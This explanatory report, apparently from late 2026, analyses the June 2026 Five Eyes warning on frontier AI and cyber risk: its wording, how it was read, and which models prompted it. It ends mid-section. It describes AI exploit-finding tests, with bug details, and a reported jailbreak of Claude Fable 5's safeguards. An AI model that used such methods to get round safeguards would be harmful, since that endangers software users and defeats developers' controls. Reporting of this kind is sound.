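# The "months, not years" timeline in the June 2026 Five Eyes AI cyber warning

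## What did the Five Eyes cyber agencies say on 22 June 2026?

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six government cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint warning about artificial intelligence (AI). The five countries form an intelligence partnership called the Five Eyes. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is three pages long and addresses company boards and executives, with the subtitle "why leaders must act now". Most of the text is familiar security advice, but it made headlines for a two-sentence forecast near the top about how far and how soon the most capable AI models would exceed expectations.

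### The partnership and the signatories

The Five Eyes began as an arrangement for sharing signals intelligence, which New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau defines as intelligence derived from electronic communications. Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement in March 1946. Canada joined in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to the NSA's *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010). The public did not learn of the agreement until 2005, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Intelligence partnerships* (2022). The name comes from a marking that restricted secret documents to the eyes of the five countries.

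Each country takes part through a signals intelligence agency. The heads of those agencies' cyber security arms signed the June statement, along with the acting head of a second American body. The directors of the signals intelligence agencies did not sign it.

| Country | Agency | Parent body | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Stephanie Crowe, head |
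| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment (CSE) | Rajiv Gupta, head |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) | Catriona Robinson, head |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) | Richard Horne, chief executive |
| United States | Cyber Security Directorate | National Security Agency (NSA) | David Imbordino, director |
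| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Nick Andersen, acting director |

Their work is mainly defensive. The Australian centre publishes alerts, runs a 24-hour hotline and leads the government's response to serious incidents, according to ASD's *Cyber security*. The Canadian centre, which opened in 2018, defends federal networks and advises the owners of critical infrastructure, including banks and telecommunications companies, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *About the Cyber Centre*. The British centre has done similar work since 2016, and the UK NCSC's *What we do at the NCSC* traces the centre's origin to parts of GCHQ and of MI5, the domestic security service. New Zealand's centre serves everyone from government departments to small businesses, according to GCSB's *National Cyber Security Centre*.

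Of the two American bodies, CISA coordinates the protection of the physical and digital infrastructure that the public relies on, while the NSA's directorate protects national security systems and the companies that supply the military. The NSA also lists combined defensive and offensive operations with other agencies among its functions.

Many news outlets identified the agencies behind the warning less precisely. Euronews (2026) attributed it to "an intelligence alliance", and The Straits Times, in *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), credited a "spy alliance" in its headline. Gizmodo's headline, *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*, also went beyond the statement, which never uses the words "catastrophe" or "imminent". NTD, in *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026), wrongly named the Five Eyes Intelligence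 Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the watchdogs that review intelligence services. Cybersecurity Dive correctly attributed the text to the five countries' cybersecurity agencies.

The looser labels have some basis, because five of the six signatories work inside signals intelligence agencies. But the labels can lead readers to think the warning rests on secret evidence, and the agencies cited no intelligence. The services that specialise in intelligence assessment did not sign. GCSB counts the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service and the National Assessments Bureau among the country's core intelligence bodies, but neither signed, and neither did the CIA or MI6.

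### From a flaw to an attack

The forecast concerns "frontier" AI models. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) had defined frontier AI four days earlier as the most advanced models of AI software, and the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) gives OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as examples. The term is relative, since a frontier model of June 2026 may be an ordinary one by December, so the forecast covers whichever models are the most advanced when someone checks it.

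A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the means of using it. Suppose a company sells software that lets employees log in to their office network from home, and its programmers forgot to limit the length of a username. A long enough username overwrites memory that the program uses for other purposes, and a stranger who chooses the extra characters well can make the server run commands. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and the carefully built username is the exploit.

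If a criminal finds the flaw first and attacks before the company has a fix, the flaw is called a zero-day, because the defenders have had no days to repair it. If a friendly researcher finds it first and reports it privately, the company can write a corrected version of the software, called a patch, and release it to customers.

After the patch is released, customers have to install it, which may mean testing it first and taking the login server out of service for a night. Meanwhile, attackers compare the old and new versions to see which lines changed and work back to the flaw. Any customer who has not installed the patch by the time attackers have a working exploit is exposed.

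AI can speed up both finding flaws and writing exploits, though a model may gain one ability before the other. In guidance on frontier models, New Zealand's NCSC wrote that models other than Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find vulnerabilities, but that making a working exploit was not an automated process. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that frontier models could "reportedly" cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours. AI is probably not the only reason attacks are speeding up. ASD has also described attackers exploiting newly published vulnerabilities faster than before, without attributing the change to AI.

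### The text, from the forecast to the closing line

The six signatories opened with a call to act swiftly, and then set a benefit against a danger. AI "will help us improve cyber defence over time", they wrote, while it already "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats". In that sentence the help lies in the future and the harm in the present. The forecast follows directly:

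The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that "frontier AI models are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations ..." They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The agencies wrote that models "are anticipated to exceed" expectations, which is weaker than saying that they will. The passive wording also leaves unclear who anticipates this, which could be the agencies themselves, the companies that build the models, or outside experts. Elsewhere the agencies used "will" freely, writing that "Breaches will occur" and that new vulnerabilities "will emerge". That makes the softer wording look deliberate, although six agencies drafting one text could also have arrived at it by compromise. They did not hedge the sentence about the timeline.

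The agencies followed the forecast with four requests to leaders: assess risk and readiness, put basic security practices first, give cyber security chiefs authority and money, and keep up as the threats change. They then said that AI already "lowers barriers for malicious actors", meaning that people with less skill can mount attacks that once needed an expert. They said it also makes attacks faster and more complex, and shortens the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. In the login example, the customer who used to have a few weeks to install the patch might now have a few days. The agencies gave no figures for these effects.

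Their conclusion was that cyber security is a core business risk and belongs with the board. Having controls is not enough, they argued, because leaders need to know that those controls will work during a real incident. Three principles came next. Products should be secure by design and in their default settings; organisations should layer their defences rather than trust a single one; and everyone should expect new vulnerabilities, zero-days included. Five practical actions followed:

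1. Reduce the attack surface, the parts of a system that an outsider can reach. Organisations should limit access and outside connections, ask whether a system needs to be exposed at all, and isolate it if not.
2. Patch faster. The agencies singled out operational systems with long update cycles, a description that fits much industrial equipment, where an update can mean stopping the machinery.
3. Address legacy systems, the old products whose makers no longer support them. A flaw in one of these may never get a patch.
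4. Strengthen controls on identity and access, so that fewer people can reach critical systems, and those who can must prove who they are.
5. Prepare for incidents in advance by testing response plans and training staff, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

The agencies acknowledged that these actions "are not new, but are now urgent", and earlier guidance had indeed recommended similar steps. The Australian centre published guidance on frontier models on 9 April. According to the summary in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyber Security Centre adopted report on frontier models' impact on cyber security*, its measures included reducing the attack surface, patching daily and using frontier models to find flaws before software goes into service. New Zealand's NCSC similarly advised government bodies that they did not need access to the most advanced models to stay protected, and that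 existing security practices would be enough. If that is right, the forecast changes the deadline for the work much more than the work itself.

The advice on using AI in defence is a little newer. The signatories wrote that adversaries already use AI to move faster and that defenders must do the same. They suggested using it to find vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond to incidents more quickly, and added that owning the most tools would not bring success. Four of the six agencies, all but the two American ones, had already given more detailed advice on this in *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which New Zealand's NCSC also published. In the May text of that guidance, ASD (2026) cautioned that a badly designed or badly governed AI system can give attackers a way in, for instance when it has too much access or acts automatically without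 safeguards. The June statement says little about that risk except that new vulnerabilities will emerge "as AI systems evolve".

On the last page, the agencies mentioned months again, writing that frontier AI is developing so fast that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This is a more modest claim than the forecast on page one, because it concerns how long assumptions stay valid and says only that they "can" become outdated that quickly.

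Two of the agencies left the forecast out of their own announcements. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), a three-paragraph summary, includes the line about outdated assumptions but omits the one about exceeding expectations. ASD also gave a different reason why assumptions become outdated, which is that AI shortens the time between discovery and exploitation. New Zealand's NCSC quoted several passages of the joint text in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), but neither sentence about months. Robinson instead told organisations to prepare for "a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents", and the centre disclosed that it was itself accessing frontier models. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*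 reproduced the full text, including the forecast.

### What the agencies left out

The signatories named no AI model or company, as NDTV and NTD pointed out. Reporters named Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in their coverage; the US government had restricted access to both that month. The three-page document also cites no sources and describes no test results or incidents. Government cyber agencies do sometimes cite sources. In its April guidance, for example, ASD (2026) pointed readers to an Anthropic blog post of 7 April and to OpenAI's December 2025 warning that its coming models would pose a high cyber security risk.

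That guidance is slightly at odds with the June forecast. ASD wrote in April that the latest developments were "not unexpected" after two years of rapid progress. Ten weeks later, its cyber security chief signed a statement anticipating that models would exceed expectations. The two statements are consistent if the agencies expected more of the technology than industry did, but they did not say whose expectations in industry they meant or what those expectations were.

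The agencies gave no probability for their forecast, so readers cannot tell whether they thought it nearly certain or only more likely than not. They also gave no end date, and "months" could mean three or twenty. Nor did they specify a measurable outcome. Checking whether models exceeded industry expectations would require a record of what the industry expected in June 2026, which the agencies did not supply. By contrast, Singapore's "months to hours", though hedged, refers to a length of time that researchers could try to measure.

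Such gaps are normal in a short appeal to executives, and a board can act on the patching advice without knowing how likely the forecast is. They matter much more to anyone checking whether the forecast came true, because the agencies did not specify what would happen within those months, and readers have since interpreted "months, not years" in several ways.

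## What was meant to happen within months?

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote "The timeline is not years, it is months" without saying in that sentence what would happen. They had just anticipated that frontier models would exceed industry expectations, "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities". The timeline could refer to when the models would exceed expectations or to when they would transform cyber capabilities.

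The difference matters because a model could beat every expectation in a laboratory in August while hospitals and banks kept defending themselves the same way until 2028. Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, applied the timeline to the transformation. *The Five Eyes AI Shift in Cyber Risk Statement* (2026), published in August by the security company IOActive, applied it to the transformation of "cyber risk", a phrase from the statement's opening lines. Risk depends on capability, but also on who has the tools and how well their targets have prepared.

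The agencies' second use of "months, not years", in the line about outdated assumptions, describes how quickly assumptions go out of date. It sets no deadline, and applies as much to an assumption that a company makes in December as to one it made in June. The forecast on page one does have a deadline, because it predicts that a change will happen within months.

Some coverage conflated the two. The AFP news agency's story in The Straits Times opened by reporting that AI models would be able to "outsmart prevailing cybersecurity know-how within months". The only sentence it quoted that mentioned months was the one about outdated assumptions.

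### Four readings

Journalists, lawyers and officials have drawn four different claims from these sentences:

- **Capability reading:** the hacking abilities of frontier models will exceed expectations within months.
- **Availability reading:** almost anyone will be able to use such abilities within months.
- **Attack reading:** AI will cause markedly worse attacks within months.
- **Planning reading:** assumptions about cyber risk go out of date within months, so organisations have only months to prepare.

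Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company can build a very capable model without releasing it, and criminals can do more damage with older models even if the most advanced ones aren't improving.

**Capability** is the reading closest to the text. Reuters adopted it on the day of publication. Satter's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber risk* reported that AI was "poised to supercharge offensive hacking capabilities" and quoted both sentences of the forecast. It led with offence, although the agencies also predicted a change in defence. TechRadar's *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* was further from the text. The agencies wrote about frontier models, which are general-purpose systems, and did not mention models specialised for attacks.

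CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available to the public "within the year", despite AI companies' efforts to restrict them. The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away* gave much the same account. Both outlets quoted the agencies as saying "months away", but the phrase does not appear in the statement. The agencies also did not say when the public would get access to any model. Their closest remark was that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors", which is in the present tense and could be true of models already on sale.

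The prediction may still be reasonable. CyberScoop supported it with its own reporting that open-source models had run about six to eight months behind those of the largest AI companies. It also quoted Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, as saying China was months or even weeks away from matching American frontier capabilities. Garbarino's claim is different, because a Chinese company or ministry could match the American models without letting the public use its own.

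The UK NCSC, one of the signatories' agencies, had also predicted wider access a year earlier. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, it judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI-enabled tools would give more state and non-state actors the means to break into systems. It expected skilled criminals to find ways around the safeguards on commercial models and sell the resulting tools as a service, which could give many people a hacking ability that the model's developer never meant to offer.

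Most of the dramatic headlines took the timeline to refer to attacks. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* opened with the claim that powerful models could be used for attacks "in a matter of months". Taken literally, that contradicts the statement, whose signatories wrote that adversaries "are already using AI to move faster and more effectively", a line Computer Weekly quoted further down. This reading therefore makes sense only as a forecast of much worse attacks than those already under way.

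CNN's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, by Regan, set a higher threshold, reporting that the agencies had warned of models whose attacks "could overwhelm the defenses of governments and businesses". The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* gave an even stronger version, which it attributed to the Guardian, saying the coming models were "capable of taking down governments and businesses". Both statements describe what a model could do, so they could be true even if nobody launched such an attack. Euronews left the models out of its headline and said the "AI cyber threat" itself was months away.

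The worst outcome in the statement is milder than any of these. The agencies warned that breaches could escalate into "major operational and financial crises" at unprepared organisations, but they did not write that AI would overwhelm or take down a government.

In separate remarks, officials came closer to predicting attacks, but did not say they would come within months. Catriona Robinson of New Zealand's NCSC expected a significant increase in incidents and said business disruption would follow, but gave no date. Two days after the joint statement, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) warned that frontier models increase "the likelihood of successful cyber attacks" and in some cases cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours.

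Five days before the statement, Richard Horne, who signed it for Britain, gave a later date in a lecture. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports him as saying that his agency thought attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical national infrastructure by 2028, which was then about 18 to 30 months away. The two forecasts are compatible, since "by 2028" allows for an earlier date and mass attacks on infrastructure may come well after the models that make them possible. But the lecture makes it hard to believe that Horne meant the June sentence as a prediction of such attacks by the autumn.

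**Planning.** ASD effectively endorsed the first half of this reading by keeping only the line about outdated assumptions in its summary. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research institute in Sydney, also treated the statement as advice about preparation. In remarks to CNN that appear in USSC's *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, she said its message was that "breaches will occur" and that organisations should therefore get ready now.

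The second half, that organisations have only months to prepare, is an inference. In *Five Eyes just put a deadline on the AI cyber threat*, Sellers and Garlick (2026) told Canadian insurance brokers that the months were a deadline. The Next Web noted that the agencies had set no fixed deadline, but also concluded that the time to act "is now measured in months rather than years". The agencies asked leaders to act immediately and offered no grace period. If adversaries already use AI, a company that plans to finish its patching in nine months is exposed throughout that time.

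### Whose expectations?

The agencies could have used "industry" to mean companies that build AI, companies that sell cyber security, or the ordinary businesses whose boards they were addressing. These groups expected very different things in June 2026.

AI developers probably expected the most, because they see their own models before anyone else does. Anthropic had already announced in April that its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software vulnerabilities. It would be much harder for a new model to exceed the developers' expectations than those of a retailer's board.

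Two sources give a partial record of what others expected. In April, the British technology trade association techUK said in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* that industry had anticipated the benefits and risks of more capable models for many years, but that the speed and scale at which vulnerabilities could be found were new. On that account, companies had foreseen the risks but misjudged the pace. In *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, the accountants' body ICAEW cited a survey in which 43% of IT decision-makers named AI-powered attacks as their biggest risk for the next 12 months. Their answers are a poor guide to what they expected models to be able to do, because a manager can rank AI as the top risk without having an opinion on whether a model will be able to take over a corporate network by October.

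The word "current" helps because it ties the comparison to what people expected on 22 June 2026. Nobody can then defend or dismiss the forecast by citing expectations that rose later, perhaps because of the warning itself. A fair check needs predictions written down before that date and specific enough to be proved wrong.

The 2025 assessment by the UK's NCSC, one of the six agencies, contains several forecasts that others can check. The NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected that skilled people would still have to be involved. "Unlikely" comes from a government scale on which each term stands for a range of probabilities. This is a government's expectation rather than an industry's, and it was 13 months old when the joint statement appeared. It is still a better yardstick than anything in the statement, because it specifies an event,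 a period and a likelihood.

### What counts as a fundamental transformation?

Horne told Sky News in April that new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities" (Manthorpe, 2026, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats amid Anthropic's new Mythos model*). The 2025 assessment had similarly predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques rather than creating new ones. If a transformation requires new kinds of attack, neither Horne nor his agency seemed to expect one soon.

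A change in quantity can be fundamental too. A burglar who can open a lock in one second instead of an hour can rob a whole street before anyone calls the police, even if the method is the same. The Canadian figures describe this kind of change, from days or weeks down to hours. A workable threshold for a fundamental change would be that AI cuts the time or skilled labour needed for an important part of real attacks by about a factor of ten, or removes the need for a skilled person altogether.

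The agencies wrote "both offensive and defensive", so the same threshold applies to defence. Faster hacking alone would not be enough; defenders would also have to work in a very different way, for example by finding and fixing most serious flaws before their software goes on sale.

### How many months make a year?

Few executives would have taken "months, not years" to mean more than 12 months, just as someone told to expect a delivery in months rather than years would feel misled if it took 20 months. Strictly, though, the phrase excludes only periods of two years or more, so someone could defend the forecast until June 2028. CyberScoop's "within the year" is also ambiguous, since it could mean by the end of 2026 or by June 2027.

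A limit of 12 months, ending on 22 June 2027, is therefore fair and perhaps generous. The evidence up to early December 2026 covers less than six months of that period. An event in that time can confirm a reading of the forecast, but the absence of one can only make the reading less likely and cannot yet refute it.

### Measuring the change

Testing the attack reading requires a baseline from before June, and sources disagree on even the basic figures. Horne said in his lecture that his agency had managed about 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical national infrastructure. Computer Weekly reported that they occurred from January to May 2026, or about 40 a month. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), published by RUSI, which hosted the lecture, gives the period as the year to May 2026, or about 17 a month. Computer Weekly may have taken "the year to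 May" to mean the calendar year so far. Someone using the wrong baseline could later report a doubling that never happened or miss a real one.

Attacks were also getting worse before the warning. In *Season 2, Episode 7* of the FBI's podcast, Brett Leatherman, who leads the bureau's cyber division, discussed the latest annual breach report from the telecommunications company Verizon. Attackers had broken in through known software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier, and the median time organisations took to fully patch a flaw known to be under attack had risen from 32 days to 43. Another increase of the same size would continue the old trend, so to support the attack reading, the numbers would have to rise faster than before and investigators would have to connect the extra harm to AI.

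The planning reading, by contrast, is too easy to confirm. Because assumptions only "can" become outdated, a single example makes the sentence true. The agencies can supply that example themselves by changing their rules. Earlier in June, CISA had cut US government officials' deadline for dealing with serious vulnerabilities to three days, citing AI threats, as Satter reported. A stricter test is whether events contradict an assumption that many organisations relied on in June 2026, such as how long they can safely wait before installing a patch.

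| Reading | What would confirm it | What would count against it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A frontier model does something in hacking that written forecasts from before 22 June 2026 called unlikely or placed later, and AI transforms real work on both offence and defence | Models improve no faster than those forecasts implied, or the gains stay in laboratory tests | 22 June 2027 |
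| Availability | Anyone can download an open-weight model, or use a closed one without vetting, that matches the hacking ability of the strongest restricted models of June 2026 | Open-weight models remain below that level, and vetting and safeguards keep the ability from most users of closed ones | 31 December 2026 on the narrow sense of "within the year"; otherwise 22 June 2027 |
| Attack | The number, speed or damage of attacks rises well above the trend from before June, and investigators trace the excess to AI | Attacks follow the earlier trend, or AI plays little part in the worst of them | 22 June 2027 |
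| Planning | Events contradict a security assumption that many organisations relied on in June 2026 | The main assumptions of June 2026 still hold, or only the agencies' own rules have changed | 22 June 2027, then again for newer assumptions, since the claim is about a rate |

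## Which AI models was the warning about?

To test the availability reading, we need to know which restricted models were the strongest in June 2026, but the agencies didn't name any. The most plausible explanation is that two models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted the warning, while the forecast was about later models. The evidence that those two models prompted the warning is fairly strong, but the evidence that the forecast was about later ones comes mostly from the wording.

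### The official trail

The best official evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the April results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "prompting international warnings to act on a rapidly transforming cyber risk landscape".

AISI did not name the warnings in that sentence, but it very probably meant the June Five Eyes statement, and perhaps others too, since it wrote of warnings in the plural. Its wording closely follows the opening of the statement, where the signatories wrote that AI "is rapidly transforming cyber risk" and that "we must act swiftly". AISI did not sign the statement, and it ran the tests that it credited with prompting the warnings, so it may overrate the tests' influence.

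Evidence from the signatories' own agencies also points to Mythos Preview. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, which was online the day before the statement, singled out the model as attracting attention from security experts and pointed readers to guidance on "frontier AI products like Claude Mythos Preview". ASD's April guidance had linked to Anthropic's blog post about the model, and Richard Horne of the UK's NCSC discussed new models in an interview that month, which Sky News tied to Mythos. Agencies in three of the five countries were therefore thinking about Mythos Preview before June, and it was almost certainly one of the models behind the warning. The case for GPT-5.5 depends almost entirely on AISI and is weaker.

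Reporters named more models. Satter wrote of officials' growing concern over Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions. AFP's story in The Straits Times added two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Cybersecurity Dive connected the warning to a US ban on offering Anthropic's models to foreigners. CyberScoop gave Fable 5 and "OpenAI's Daybreak" as examples of models with advanced hacking abilities, but Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* explained that Daybreak is a security programme that uses several OpenAI models. None of these reports attributed the names to a signatory, so they are weak evidence of what the agencies meant.

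### What Anthropic reported in April

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published the same day, describes a month of tests at the company. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and reported any flaw it found with a demonstration. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs.

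Mythos Preview could reportedly find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Computers send data over the internet in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start, so an attacker could report a start about two billion places away from any real one. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions overflowed, and it treated the start as both before the gap and after the last piece received. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed.

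An attacker could use this flaw to crash a machine remotely and repeatedly, but not to take it over. The team ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for under $20,000 in total, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The bigger change was in writing exploits. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its previous model, Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partial control of the processor in 29 more cases.

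A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects and scored results on a five-step scale, from a basic crash to full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten programs, all fully patched. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a remote machine and found a complete exploit the next morning.

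Other results were more modest. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. The model also found a way for a program inside a virtual machine to corrupt the host computer's memory, but failed to build an exploit from it.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because more than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its findings so that anyone could later confirm the company already had them. Its estimate of more than a thousand further critical flaws is less certain. Human reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and the estimate assumes the same rate for the rest. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to reviewers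 first, so the 198 may not be typical. The company also had a commercial interest in an impressive result, although AISI's own tests in April and Mozilla's use of the model on Firefox broadly support its claims.

Carlini and colleagues expected models like this to favour defenders in the long run, but thought attackers might gain first if developers released them carelessly. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from the public and shared it through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, along with more than 40 other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries on 2 June.

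OpenAI made the opposite choice and released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. By early May, testing suggested that it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). OpenAI relied on safeguards that vary with the customer. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to write an exploit for a published vulnerability. The public version refuses. For security professionals whom OpenAI has vetted, the model writes the exploit but will not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for a smaller group under closer monitoring, will do both.

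### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request and passed anything related to hacking to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Mythos 5 had no such safeguard for hacking, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

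A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of request, while a universal one makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its release, though Anthropic acknowledged that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Two days later, on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted the administration that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who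 said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The Commerce Department followed with a letter at 5:21 p.m., using export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it switched the models off for everyone, and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

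Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave a fuller explanation over the weekend. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan recounts that Semafor reported another concern, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had for this, and Anthropic told the publication that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

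Anthropic's main defence was that the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing special. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws, and that this turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the government lifted the controls on 30 June, reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, but all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do that too, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. CyberScoop had likewise reported on the older Claude models and Chinese open-source ones.

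Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report.

The officials based their case more on the model than on those particular results. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Both sides could be right, since the researchers may have got ordinary results from an unusually capable model. If so, the important question is whether the same technique could also have unlocked the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it did not expose any. The company's claim about older models is specific enough for anyone with the report to repeat the test, and the officials offered no comparable evidence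 in public. But the comparison with older models does not show how Fable 5's safeguards would have held up against a more determined attacker.

The order is only indirect evidence of what the six agencies meant ten days later. It shows that part of the US government saw Mythos-level hacking ability as a security threat, but it came from the Commerce Department, which includes neither the NSA nor CISA. The order also applied to citizens of the other four Five Eyes countries, which would have made it awkward for their agencies to name Fable 5 or Mythos 5 in a joint statement with the Americans. That may be one reason the statement named no model, though the agencies have not said so.

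### Who could use the models on 22 June?

| Model | Access on 22 June 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Public | Anyone, with safeguards against hacking requests; vetted defenders met fewer refusals |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Public | Anyone, with safeguards; the US order did not cover it |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Limited | Defenders whom OpenAI had verified |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited | Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing |
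| Claude Fable 5 | Disabled | Nobody; it had been public from 9 to 12 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Disabled | Nobody; Glasswing partners had it from 9 to 12 June |

Mythos Preview stayed available because the order covered only the two newer models. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. After the order, Anthropic withdrew an invitation for the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, to join Glasswing. Anthropic did not explain how it decided who could keep the model.

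According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), the company gave verified defenders the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, the day the statement came out. An early version had mainly refused fewer security tasks than GPT-5.5, without being much better at them, but the full version was also more capable. The six agencies can hardly have drafted a joint text in response to a model released that same day, although OpenAI had discussed its plans with the US government beforehand.

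When the warning came out, the public had been able to use GPT-5.5 for about two months, and only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using hacking abilities close to those of Mythos Preview. The table therefore makes it harder to describe the warning as being about abilities that only a few companies could access.

### Existing models or their successors?

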